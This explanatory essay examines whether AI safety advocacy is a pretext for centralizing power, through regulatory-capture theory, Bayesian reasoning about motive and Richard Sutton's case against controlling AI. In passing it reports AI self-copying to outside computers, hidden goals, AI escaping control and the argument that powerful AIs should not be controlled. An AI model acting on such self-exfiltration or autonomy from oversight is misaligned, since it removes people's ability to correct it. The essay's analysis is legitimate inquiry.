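# Is AI Safety Advocacy a Pretext for Centralizing Power?

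## What the charge says and what would make it true

AI safety advocates warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do grave harm, up to human extinction, and they ask companies and governments to restrain it. They include people who run AI companies, former employees of those companies, academics and campaigners. Critics accuse some or all of them of using the danger as a pretext. On September 11, 2025, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told a conference in Shanghai that the fear of AI was exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

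That sentence is a mild accusation. It alleges an exaggeration and a benefit, and the verb "stoked" hints at a purpose, but it doesn't specify the benefit or mention control. Other critics name various benefits. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three stories in circulation and rejects them all. In one, companies talk up the danger because a product that could kill everyone must be impressive. In another, they want to distract the public from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the most popular, they want rules that allow only a few large, politically connected companies to build AI. This last accusation is about power, and it is usually what people mean when they call AI safety a pretext for centralization.

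The companies under suspicion are mostly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. The rules under suspicion include licensing, which requires official permission to train or release a model. Many rules apply only above a threshold of training compute (the computation used to train a model), cost or revenue. Some accusers build or use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. Strict licensing could end this practice. Other accusers are accelerationists, who believe AI should advance as fast as possible with few restrictions. Sutton starts from AI succession, in which AI systems take over the leading role in the world from humans, an outcome some researchers accept or welcome.

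### Four claims in one accusation

The full accusation bundles together four claims:

1. People exaggerate the danger of AI.
2. Those who warn of it benefit from the warning.
3. Their remedies would concentrate control over AI.
4. Gaining that control is why they warn.

An accusation is a pretext charge only if it includes the claim about motive, because only that claim accuses the advocates of pretending. A critic who makes only the first three claims is saying that the advocates are mistaken, that they gain from their mistake and that their proposals are dangerous, which may be reason enough to oppose them.

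Two invented cases show how easily one of these claims can be true while another is false. In the first, a retired virologist with no money in AI reads the arguments, becomes frightened, and campaigns for a law under which only three approved laboratories may train large models. The virologist is sincere, but few proposals could centralize power more. In the second, an insurance broker who sells cover against AI accidents and cares only about commissions tells every customer that AI systems will soon cause expensive disasters. If the disasters come, the broker was right despite having a financial motive.

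Or suppose a chief executive calls for strict testing in order to ruin smaller rivals, but the legislature exempts every company below a high threshold, and the law ends up binding only the executive's company. The motive is as bad as the charge alleges, but the centralization never happens. A schoolteacher who overstates the danger in a local newspaper and asks only for more research has exaggerated without gaining or centralizing anything.

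Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Judging whether people exaggerate the danger requires evidence about AI systems. Accounts and shareholdings show who benefits. The text of a bill, along with an estimate of who could afford to comply, helps show whether it would concentrate control. Motive is the hardest to establish because it takes private letters, lobbying records, and the choices people make when their financial interests conflict with their stated beliefs. People are therefore often tempted to infer motive from effect, arguing that because a rule would help large companies, those companies invented the danger to get it. Economists have argued about that inference for half a century.

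### Capture, and the people who profit from other people's morals

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Most discussions trace the idea to the Chicago economist George Stigler's article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

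The reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which an industry with political influence can use to keep out competitors. The industry could ask for cash instead, but cash attracts newcomers who will want a share, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. He argued that existing refiners preferred the quota to a subsidy because they would have had to split a subsidy with every new refinery. Airlines did even better, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk carrier to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

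A licensing rule for AI would be a barrier of just this sort, so the suspicion has respectable precedent. AI regulation may also be unusually prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and a gap in knowledge between industry and regulator as conditions that favor capture, and AI has all of them. Officials who know that they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it, and those companies have a stake in the advice they give. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly on these grounds, grants that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

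Stigler's theory supports the accusers less than its most famous line suggests. A ProMarket retrospective published fifty years later lists that line first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article because it overclaims. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He also found that politics often favors small firms, because they have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output. The original oil quotas, for example, let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. This pattern may not carry over to frontier AI, which has few firms, because Stigler saw it in industries with many. But it does mean one has to look at a particular rule to learn whom it favors.

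A rule can favor large firms without being a bad rule or a plot. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports two examples from Sam Peltzman, the economist who extended Stigler's theory. American law requires drug makers to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, and its compliance costs drove many smaller banks out. Both laws concentrated their industries, but that doesn't imply that anyone invented the problem of bad drugs or bank failures to achieve this.

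Stigler took the shortcut openly. In a later note he wrote that analysts should deduce the intended effects of a law from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the passage in order to reject it. Any regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners always turns some up. They define capture as a repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and they ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

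- an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that someone benefits and has a motive is not enough to meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss admit that they will miss some real cases this way. The standard still seems about right for an accusation of bad faith.

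In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railroads, though that supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only what one interested observer predicted. The letter is good evidence of what Olney wanted but poor evidence of what the commission did. An indiscreet email from an AI executive about a regulator would have the same limitation.

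Capture theory deals with the firms and explains little about the campaigners on the same side. The usual model for the campaigners comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they remove competition that day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups, the Baptists to make the moral case in public and the bootleggers to put money into politics.

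The coal industry supplied one of Yandle's best cases. The American Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern states celebrated, since the rule took away the advantage of the cleaner western coal. So did most environmental groups. The coal producers' profit is no evidence at all that the environmentalists did not care about the air. In the same way, a company that stands to gain from an AI safety rule does not thereby show that the rule's other supporters are insincere. (Their sincerity does not make the rule a good one either. The scrubbers were a poor bargain for anyone who paid an electricity bill.)

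Yandle also describes something closer to a pretext. In the late 1990s, he writes, the bootleggers began to "show up in Baptist costumes". Members of Congress from oil-producing regions were attacking the subsidy for ethanol, a fuel that American producers make from corn, and the corn growers' association suddenly took up global warming and celebrated Earth Day 1998. The timing revealed the growers' motive, because their concern appeared when the subsidy was in danger. The similar questions for AI are when the people who warn about it began to do so, and whether they had a company to protect at the time.

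Yandle also remarked that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists care about its principle. Baptists might support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would. Similarly, a company that wants safety should be able to accept a version of a rule that gives the same protection without the commercial advantage, while a company that wants the advantage will fight for the clause that provides it.

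### Why a bad motive does not make the danger smaller

Even if the accusers are right about somebody's motive, the size of the danger doesn't change. Inferring that a claim is false from where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates a closely related fallacy with industrialists who produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the legal limits. The studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

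*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, by the philosopher Kevin Klement (2002), examines when a belief's origin bears on whether it is true. If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as good eyesight at close range in daylight, its origin is a reason to think it true. If it comes from an unreliable process, it loses that support, but this doesn't show that it is false. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. A belief's origin is a reason to think it false only if the process produces falsehoods more often than truths, and such processes are rare. Greed is not obviously one of them. A company that profits from frightening people would frighten them whether or not the danger existed, so its warnings are not evidence either way.

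Questioning motives does undermine one argument that AI is dangerous, which is that "even the people who build it are afraid". This argument infers that the danger is real because that would best explain the builders' fear. Anyone may then propose a better explanation, such as profit, and Klement counts that as a legitimate reply. The reply defeats the argument from the builders' fear but doesn't affect any argument about how AI systems actually behave.

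But most people cannot assess those other arguments. A legislator who has to decide what a future model might do relies on someone else's testimony, and as Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes, the origin of testimony matters in a way that the origin of an argument does not. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject. If the novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice should put more trust in the unbiased one. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did.

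The researchers behind that 5% need not have lied, because interests can bias an honest judgment, as Goldman says. The pretext charge tends to overlook the executive who fully believes the warning, partly because believing it is profitable. The other side has interests too, since anyone who sells AI or has invested in it gains when the public is calm and legislators don't intervene. Goldman concedes that both experts often have something at stake, in which case the novice learns little from comparing their interests.

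The number of people who believe a claim is limited evidence that it is true. Goldman shows that a second believer adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who believe whatever a guru says therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. Similarly, a thousand signatures on an open letter are weaker evidence to the extent that the signers took their view from one another, and the same applies to a thousand posts that repeat the pretext charge.

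### Weighing evidence about motive

Goldman's result comes from a general rule for updating beliefs, and the same rule applies to motives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Evidence that is about equally probable under both has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds, however vivid it is.

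The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a frontier developer warns that AI is dangerous. The "moat" hypothesis is that it wants a licensing rule that will keep out its rivals, and the sincere hypothesis is that its leaders mean what they say. An observer gives the moat hypothesis starting odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%.

The company now publicly calls for licensing. A company seeking protection from competitors would very likely do this (say 0.9), and a sincere one probably would too (say 0.75). The ratio is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.30 and the probability from 20% to 23%. The observer learns so little because the call is not a costly signal, which CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines as a statement or action that harms the sender if it backs down or fails to follow through. Praising a law that nobody has drafted yet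 commits a company to very little.

Then a leak shows that the company's lobbyists have been working privately against the bill it had called for. A company that wanted the moat would want the bill, so it would seldom do this (0.1, given that it has already made the public call). A sincere company might do it somewhat more often, because it thinks the bill is badly drafted or because its sales department won an internal argument (0.2). The likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the probability that the company wanted the moat falls to 13%. The lobbying is evidence against the accusation that the company wanted the rule to shut out rivals, even though it looks like hypocrisy.

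The same leak becomes evidence against the company's sincerity if the alleged motive is different. On the "hype" hypothesis, the company talks about danger to make its product look powerful and itself look responsible, and it wants no rule at all. If this hypothesis has the same starting odds against sincerity and gets the same small boost from the public call, the leak raises its probability to 47%, because private opposition is three times as likely under hype (0.6) as it is for a sincere company (0.2).

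| Alleged motive | At the start | After the public call | After the private lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat: wants the rule, to exclude rivals | 20% | 23% | 13% |
| Hype: wants the attention and no rule | 20% | 23% | 47% |

An accuser who cites a company's public call for regulation as proof that it wants a moat, and its private lobbying against regulation as proof of bad faith, is making two different charges. The lobbying makes the second more likely and the first less likely. It may be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or dismantle the rules that bind them. A company can be guilty of this without ever having wanted a licensing regime. Carpenter and Moss think that most talk of capture in recent decades has been about the corrosive kind.

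Much depends on the figure for the sincere company. If legislators draft bills so badly that a sincere company would oppose half of them, the 0.2 becomes 0.5, the ratio for hype drops from 3 to 1.2, and the leak is hardly more informative than the public call was. It also matters what the lobbyists asked for, because a company might fight a bill only until legislators add an exemption that the company can use and its rivals cannot. Its opposition to the first draft would then be a step toward the moat, and an observer who knew only that it had lobbied against the bill would move the odds the wrong way.

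## Richard Sutton's claim that fear of AI serves those who want control

Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error how to get more reward. Before he spoke in Shanghai, he had lectured for years on who should control AI and whether humans should mind AI replacing them. Those lectures are mostly about fear itself. He also says that somebody benefits from the fear, but this accusation is a small part of the lectures and is easy to confuse with the rest.

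### What Sutton has said since 2015

Sutton had accepted the idea of AI succeeding humanity before he made this claim. In a 2015 talk, according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he imagined that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not "the final form of intelligent life". He later told the magazine that humanity's understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans".

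In 2023 he gave three talks within six weeks that linked this view to a political one. "AI Narratives", given in Edmonton on May 26, was about why people fear AI. According to a Korean blogger's summary, *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, Sutton traced the fear to the long history of strong tribes killing or enslaving weak ones. People expect that history to repeat with AI as the stronger tribe, he said, and conclude that they must control AI so that it serves only them. Sutton disagreed with that conclusion.

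On June 21 Sutton spoke in Toronto about alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to define them. People with different goals mostly manage to live together, and he saw no reason why people and AIs could not. He suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, and that it would be unethical to keep powerful ones as slaves. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

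Sutton then gave a keynote, "AI Succession", at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 7. That month, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

The next year Sutton was the guest in Daniel Faggella's *Richard Sutton* (2024), an episode of a podcast series about humanity's possible successors, subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Times of AI's *Richard Sutton's Bold Stand*, a secondhand account of what seems to be the same interview, also attributes to him the engineering argument that one failure can spread everywhere if all AI systems share a single goal, whereas independent systems can adapt. Four days after the episode came out, Liron Shapira objected in Doom Debates' *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments* (2024) to Sutton's view that AI is a force for progress and not a risk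 on the scale of nuclear weapons.

Sutton made regulation his main political subject in 2025, after he won the Turing Award. "The doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown," he said that March in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"* (2025). He feared that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems and was disappointed in fellow researchers for "playing into" this.

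On May 22 Sutton gave his first large public presentation since the award, according to *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where he is chief scientific advisor. This time he gave examples of what he means by centralized control: pauses in AI development, safety requirements and limits on computing power. *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that he likened them to ways of controlling populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", which Ground News' *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* explains as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit.

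Two weeks later, in Singapore, a moderator mentioned people who want AI developed behind closed doors for safety. Sutton answered that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He warned that central authorities would "take too much power and abuse it", or bring a "sclerotic friction" into people's lives. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, he wrote that with AI as with people, "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety".

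In his Shanghai speech on September 11, Sutton referred to organizations and people who stoke fear and benefit from it. Four days later, at a forum in Heidelberg, a journalist asked him about a proposal for a United Nations framework for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). Sutton strongly opposed it. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) quotes him as wanting "permissionless innovation" and describes him as a libertarian. He said that if people want someone to be in control, it will be some government, and "maybe it would be Donald Trump who is in control".

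Sutton has said less in 2026 about fear of AI serving those who want control. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes an hour-long lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how to build a learning agent. In a long conversation with two investors, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), he criticized large language models and the energy that companies spend on them, but did not bring up the accusation.

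### How much of this is a pretext charge

The table sets his statements about fear and control against the four claims that make up the charge.

| Statement | Danger exaggerated | Someone benefits | Remedies concentrate control | Control is the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, interview | Yes | No | No | No |
| May 2025, Edmonton | Implied | No | Yes | No |
| June 2025, Singapore | Implied | No | Yes | Unclear |
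| September 11, 2025, Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Implied | Hinted |
| September 15, 2025, Heidelberg | Not directly | No | Yes | No |
| Abstract, Los Angeles | Not directly | No | Yes | No |

The word "really" makes the Singapore remark ambiguous. It could mean that safety advocates use safety as a cover for their true aim, or that their proposals amount to centralized control whether they intend it or not. The rest of the answer fits the second, milder reading better, since Sutton said there that calls for control are rooted in fear.

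That explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea of a pretext, because people who call for control out of fear believe their own warnings, though they may be foolish or dangerous. In Heidelberg, Sutton even included himself among the fearful, saying that people reach for "a control that we have never really had" because they are afraid of being controlled.

Both accounts could be true of different people. A few organizations might spread the fear for gain while many more people sincerely share it, which would be Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists. The Shanghai Municipal Government's report of the speech includes no names or evidence, so it is unclear who the bootleggers would be, or whether they would gain money, votes, research grants or attention. In the same report, Sutton also attributes part of the fear to the politicization of AI, including geopolitical competition and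 worries about bias and jobs. That fear could arise without anyone spreading it deliberately. China Daily carried the same text, so the two pages are only one source for his exact words.

It is also unsafe to guess whom Sutton means. Hemmadi, not Sutton, draws the contrast with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned of catastrophe. When BetaKit asked Sutton how it felt to join them as a Turing laureate, he called them "great guys". He complained that colleagues were helping others to demonize the field, which is an accusation of poor judgment.

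Sutton was well placed to know if an AI company was deliberately stoking fear. According to his Stanford biography, he helped found DeepMind's Alberta laboratory in 2017 and worked there until it closed in 2023. He therefore spent six years at one of the companies that critics most often suspect. An account of managers there planning to frighten legislators would be strong evidence, but he gives none in these talks. His authority as a scientist lends some weight to his view that the danger is exaggerated, though equally decorated colleagues disagree. It lends much less to his claim about the private motives of unnamed people.

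### The argument for resisting control

The larger part of what Sutton says is an argument about politics, and it doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Put together from the 2025 talks, it runs:

1. Calls to control AI resemble calls to control people.
2. Both kinds of call come from fear, and from dividing the world into "us" and "them".
3. Central control ends badly, in authoritarian rule or stagnation, because it destroys cooperation.
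4. So people should resist calls for central control over AI, as they should resist calls for central control over people.

The resemblance is looser than it first appears, because in Toronto Sutton was talking about control over AI systems, meaning who sets their goals and whether they may set their own. A pause or a compute limit, the examples he used in Edmonton, would instead restrict the people who build those systems.

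Sutton's comparison of AI restrictions to tariffs and censorship requires no theory of machine rights when the restrictions fall on developers. But states also restrict the people who make medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Requiring a company to test a model before releasing it resembles requiring an airworthiness certificate at least as much as it resembles banning a newspaper, and according to reports, Sutton does not argue for his comparison. The comparison is strongest for open-weight models, because a ban on releasing them is a ban on publishing something.

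The case against controlling AI systems themselves depends largely on whether they have moral standing, meaning interests that it would be wrong to ignore. Sutton's talk of slavery may be fair if an AI can suffer, but not if it can't. Sutton regards having goals as the essence of intelligence, but a chess program has a goal and hardly anyone thinks it deserves freedom. Even full moral standing doesn't exempt anyone from rules, as pilots have it and still need a license. Sutton concedes that some systems need limits when he makes an exception for self-driving cars, and somebody has to decide how far that exception extends.

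Copying is the more serious difference, and Sutton has raised it himself. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that future robots will be digital and "easy to copy". In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he discussed an AI that sends copies of itself around the world to learn things and report back. Human societies stay plural partly because people can't do this. Each person takes about twenty years to raise and forms their own opinions. An AI that doubled its numbers every month, if it could find the hardware, would outnumber humanity in under three years (33 doublings make 8.6 billion), and free speech and free trade have never included a participant that could do this.

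Sutton has a partial reply. He thinks a central mind could not safely absorb what its copies had learned, because the incoming knowledge might contain viruses or "hidden goals", and the mind could lose itself. His business partner Khurram Javed adds, in the Sequoia conversation, that no system can fully model another as complex as itself, so there will always be many minds. Both points are reasons to doubt that a single AI will absorb all the others, but a million copies with similar goals could still act as a bloc. Safety researchers also worry about hidden goals. Sutton differs from them over who should check for them, since in his example each mind protects itself.

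Sutton's claim about fear is partly right as history, since people have often invented a threatening "them" to justify control. But in the tribal past that he uses to explain the fear, a great many weak tribes were right to be afraid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who debated Sutton in Toronto, made a better objection to the fear itself when he said there are "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Whether that is true depends on which cases count, since humans hunted the great auk and Steller's sea cow to extinction without hating them. Some concern about AI also involves no "them" and is more like an engineer's wish to test a bridge.

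Sutton is more convincing about central control, provided that it means domination. BTA reports him as saying that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control, and there are plenty of examples in twentieth-century history. But a safety requirement falls well short of domination. Food inspectors exercise central authority, and the result is not a dystopia. Central authority has also made people freer. Sutton remarked in Heidelberg that the modern world has no slavery, but American slavery ended because a central government won a war and amended the constitution. His argument therefore has more force against a world authority that decides who may build AI than against a duty to publish test results, though he treats both as the same kind of thing.

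Some people who warn about AI share Sutton's dislike of concentrated power and oppose centralization on safety grounds. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio objects to letting one country and one organization build the most powerful AI because it creates a "single point of failure". A leader could seize the system for malicious ends, or a mistake could let it escape control. This is close to Sutton's reported argument about fragility. Bengio also fears the opposite extreme, which he calls anarchy, and wants something in between.

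Nor does resisting governments by itself produce a decentralized world. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), points out that AI improves with ever more computing power, data and energy, so that the few parties able to afford the largest systems may capture most of their value. Barak worries that concentration of power could be the "default path". If so, a victory over the regulators would leave the companies with the data centers in charge. (Barak is uneasy about the regulators' route too, and warns that centralized means may fail to bring about a decentralized future.)

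Sutton can answer this only with a technical prediction. He expects agents that learn from their own experience and use far less power to replace the present approach. At MIT he said that the core of such an agent might take up "something like five pages of code", and his new company hopes to run one on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. An AI like that would be hard for anyone to monopolize or license. Javed admits that a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts is impossible with current hardware and hopes for it in five to ten years. Even then, efficiency would let more people run agents without removing the advantage of size. A one-gigawatt data center could power 50 million agents at 20 watts each, not counting cooling, while a household might run a few.

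### Whether the argument needs succession

Part of the case for resisting control works for anyone. A person who is horrified by the thought of AI replacing humans may still not want Donald Trump, or any other president, to decide what AI may do. But that person has another danger to set against it, and a simple inequality shows how succession changes the comparison. Central control is worth having if

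Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which control lowers the probability that AI displaces humanity, L is how bad displacement would be, and C is the harm that the control itself does.

If someone thinks displacement would be 100 times as bad as living under the proposed controls, the controls are worth having only if they lower its probability by more than one percentage point. A reduction of five points would justify them, but half a point would not. So an opponent of succession can still agree with Sutton in rejecting the controls, but only with evidence that the danger is small or that the controls would not work.

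Sutton doesn't need that evidence, because his beliefs about succession bring the left side close to zero. If AI displacing humans is acceptable, L is close to zero. If it is also inevitable, as he says, Δp is close to zero too, and any harm from control is enough to condemn it. This seems to be the main link between his acceptance of succession and his hostility to control. It also explains why the comparison with tariffs may sound sensible to him and frivolous to someone who fears extinction.

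Sutton told Patel that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His argument has four steps: no government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's first premise seems to conflict with his warnings, because if no organization can dominate, safety advocates can't bring about the central control he fears. The two are consistent if governments are strong enough to abuse their own citizens and hold back their own researchers but too divided to stop AI everywhere. In that case, national safety rules and an effective worldwide regime need separate arguments, since Sutton's premise implies that the worldwide regime is unachievable.

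Even if succession is inevitable, it could still turn out well or badly, as Sutton acknowledged to Patel. Patel accepted all four steps but pressed him on this point, noting that the Nazis were human and that nobody would calmly hand them the future because they were kin. He suggested that people should give AIs good values, as parents do with children, without planning their lives for them. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values on which everyone agrees, then proposed as one that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

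For someone who rejects succession, this is the most attractive of Sutton's claims, but it is hard to reconcile with the others. Anyone who refuses succession needs some protection against beings with far more intelligence and power. If no authority may restrain those beings, the right to refuse depends on their willingness to respect it.

### Power for the most intelligent, dominance for nobody

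In Heidelberg, Sutton compared his ideal society to coral reefs and jungles, where many forces compete and none completely dominates. He said the same of nations. Four days earlier, in Shanghai, he had included among his tenets for realistic forecasting that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. If so, it is not obvious what keeps those agents from dominating.

He could mean that there will be many highly intelligent agents, matched closely enough that none can rule the others. This reading makes the two statements consistent, and it fits what he told Sequoia Capital's hosts, that if all goes well there will be "a single design" and "many minds". But the balance would be among the AIs. Humans, being less intelligent, would hold little of the power, and the lack of a single ruler wouldn't by itself protect them. When one host asked whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton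 said he didn't think so and expected the world to become more interesting for them, but this is a hope that doesn't follow from a balance of power among AIs.

Sutton allows that augmented humans might keep up, but then the outcome depends on who can afford the augmentation. Or he may be thinking of trade, in which weaker parties often do well because stronger ones gain from dealing with them. But trade among humans rests on laws, backed by a state, that stop the strong from taking things. Even in his example of nations, where no nation dominates all the others, nearly every one has a central government that claims the final say over force within its borders.

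In Toronto, Agüera y Arcas pointed to the same tension. He liked Sutton's ecological way of thinking and noted that it conflicts with the view of intelligence as rank in a hierarchy, where the smarter party takes over. Sutton agreed and said he wanted to avoid dominance. But his last step, that succession is inevitable, depends on something like that view. Without it, very intelligent agents might simply live alongside everyone else, as many very intelligent people do. If Sutton does rely on it, he shares a premise with the people who fear domination by AI.

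### Sutton's own stakes

Sutton's claim that some people benefit from fear of AI also raises the question of who benefits when the public is not afraid. He has worked in commercial AI for much of the past decade, first at DeepMind and then as a research scientist at Keen Technologies, a startup founded by the game programmer John Carmack. In 2023 he also co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, which makes all its research freely available. He said in Singapore that this was so no country could "dominate and control" it.

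Sutton's stake grew in July 2026, when he left Keen to start Oak Lab with Javed, his former student, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Oak Lab aims to build the 20-watt agent. Sutton mentioned that, on the day of the Sequoia recording, he had talked to his hosts about investing.

Some rules would hurt Oak Lab more than its competitors. Much safety testing takes place before release, on the assumption that the model won't change afterward. Oak Lab wants agents whose internal parameters keep changing as they work, so a certificate from last month would be weak evidence about the agent in use today. A limit on computing power would instead constrain the companies that train enormous language models and barely affect a lab with tiny energy needs.

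In Edmonton, Sutton spoke against both safety requirements and compute limits. His opposition to safety requirements is little evidence of sincerity, since it suits his interests. His opposition to compute limits is better evidence, but only modestly, because he was still at Keen and founded Oak Lab fourteen months later. He was untroubled by the prospect of AI succeeding humanity in 2015, two years before DeepMind's Alberta laboratory existed, and was arguing for decentralization in 2023. His views are therefore older than the company that might profit from them, unlike those of the corn growers in Yandle's example, who took up global warming when their subsidy was in danger. If this counts in Sutton's favor, it should also count in favor of safety advocates who worried about AI before they had anything to gain from saying so.

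### Others who accept succession

Other people who accept succession mostly don't make the pretext charge, which suggests that the charge doesn't follow naturally from accepting it. According to Jacobin, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", an accusation of prejudice. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants and worries more about cultural evolution than about technology. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who has long wanted to build something smarter than himself, expects such machines to take about as much interest in people as people take in ants. Agüera y Arcas, who shares some of Sutton's outlook but may not welcome successors as Sutton does, blamed the fear on a habit of thinking in hierarchies. None of these views about the danger, or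 about the psychology of the people who fear it, requires that anyone be lying.

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build general AI, comes closest to Sutton's politics. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) argues for AI that runs on networks with no central owner, and describes OpenAI's policy as a proposal to "centralize on our team". He can also imagine a good succession, if humans choose it over the course of generations. But he takes the danger seriously, hopes like the "doomers" that his family survives, and says that decentralization is not automatically safe. He mentions colleagues who doubt that Anthropic really plans to slow down, as it says it might. They suspect the company of empty talk, which points away from the idea that it wants control through a slowdown. Goertzel also discloses that he has his "own horse" in the race.

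Faggella, who interviewed Sutton in 2024, shows that one can welcome succession and still want control. He hopes for what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Most conceivable successors would not be worthy, and a mistake might be permanent, so he has reason to care who builds AI and how. He has argued for international governance of AI. In terms of the inequality, he would count a good succession as a gain but counts a bad one as a very large loss.

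This combination of views seems to be largely Sutton's own. Accepting that AI will succeed humanity makes it easier to dismiss the danger, and his libertarianism makes him suspicious of authority, but the claim that people stoke fear for their own benefit needs evidence about those people. Yann LeCun, who named executives and accused them of lobbying in 2023, did not base his argument on succession.

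## The open-source accusation of 2023 and its later forms

LeCun was responding to proposals for licensing the most capable AI models. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licenses away. He also asked for independent audits and for tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one for whether it can copy itself to outside computers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

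Altman wanted to spare small developers. He suggested drawing the line at some amount of training compute or, better, at some dangerous ability, such as helping to create new biological agents, and leaving less capable open-source models below it. This is weak evidence of good faith, since a company that wanted to shut out rivals would lose nothing by exempting developers too small to compete with it. His answer to Senator Cory Booker is more revealing. Booker asked whether it was dangerous to have only a few companies at the frontier, and Altman saw "benefits and danger", because fewer companies are easier to watch. He regarded some concentration as a safety measure. (Large companies did not all agree. IBM's witness opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.)

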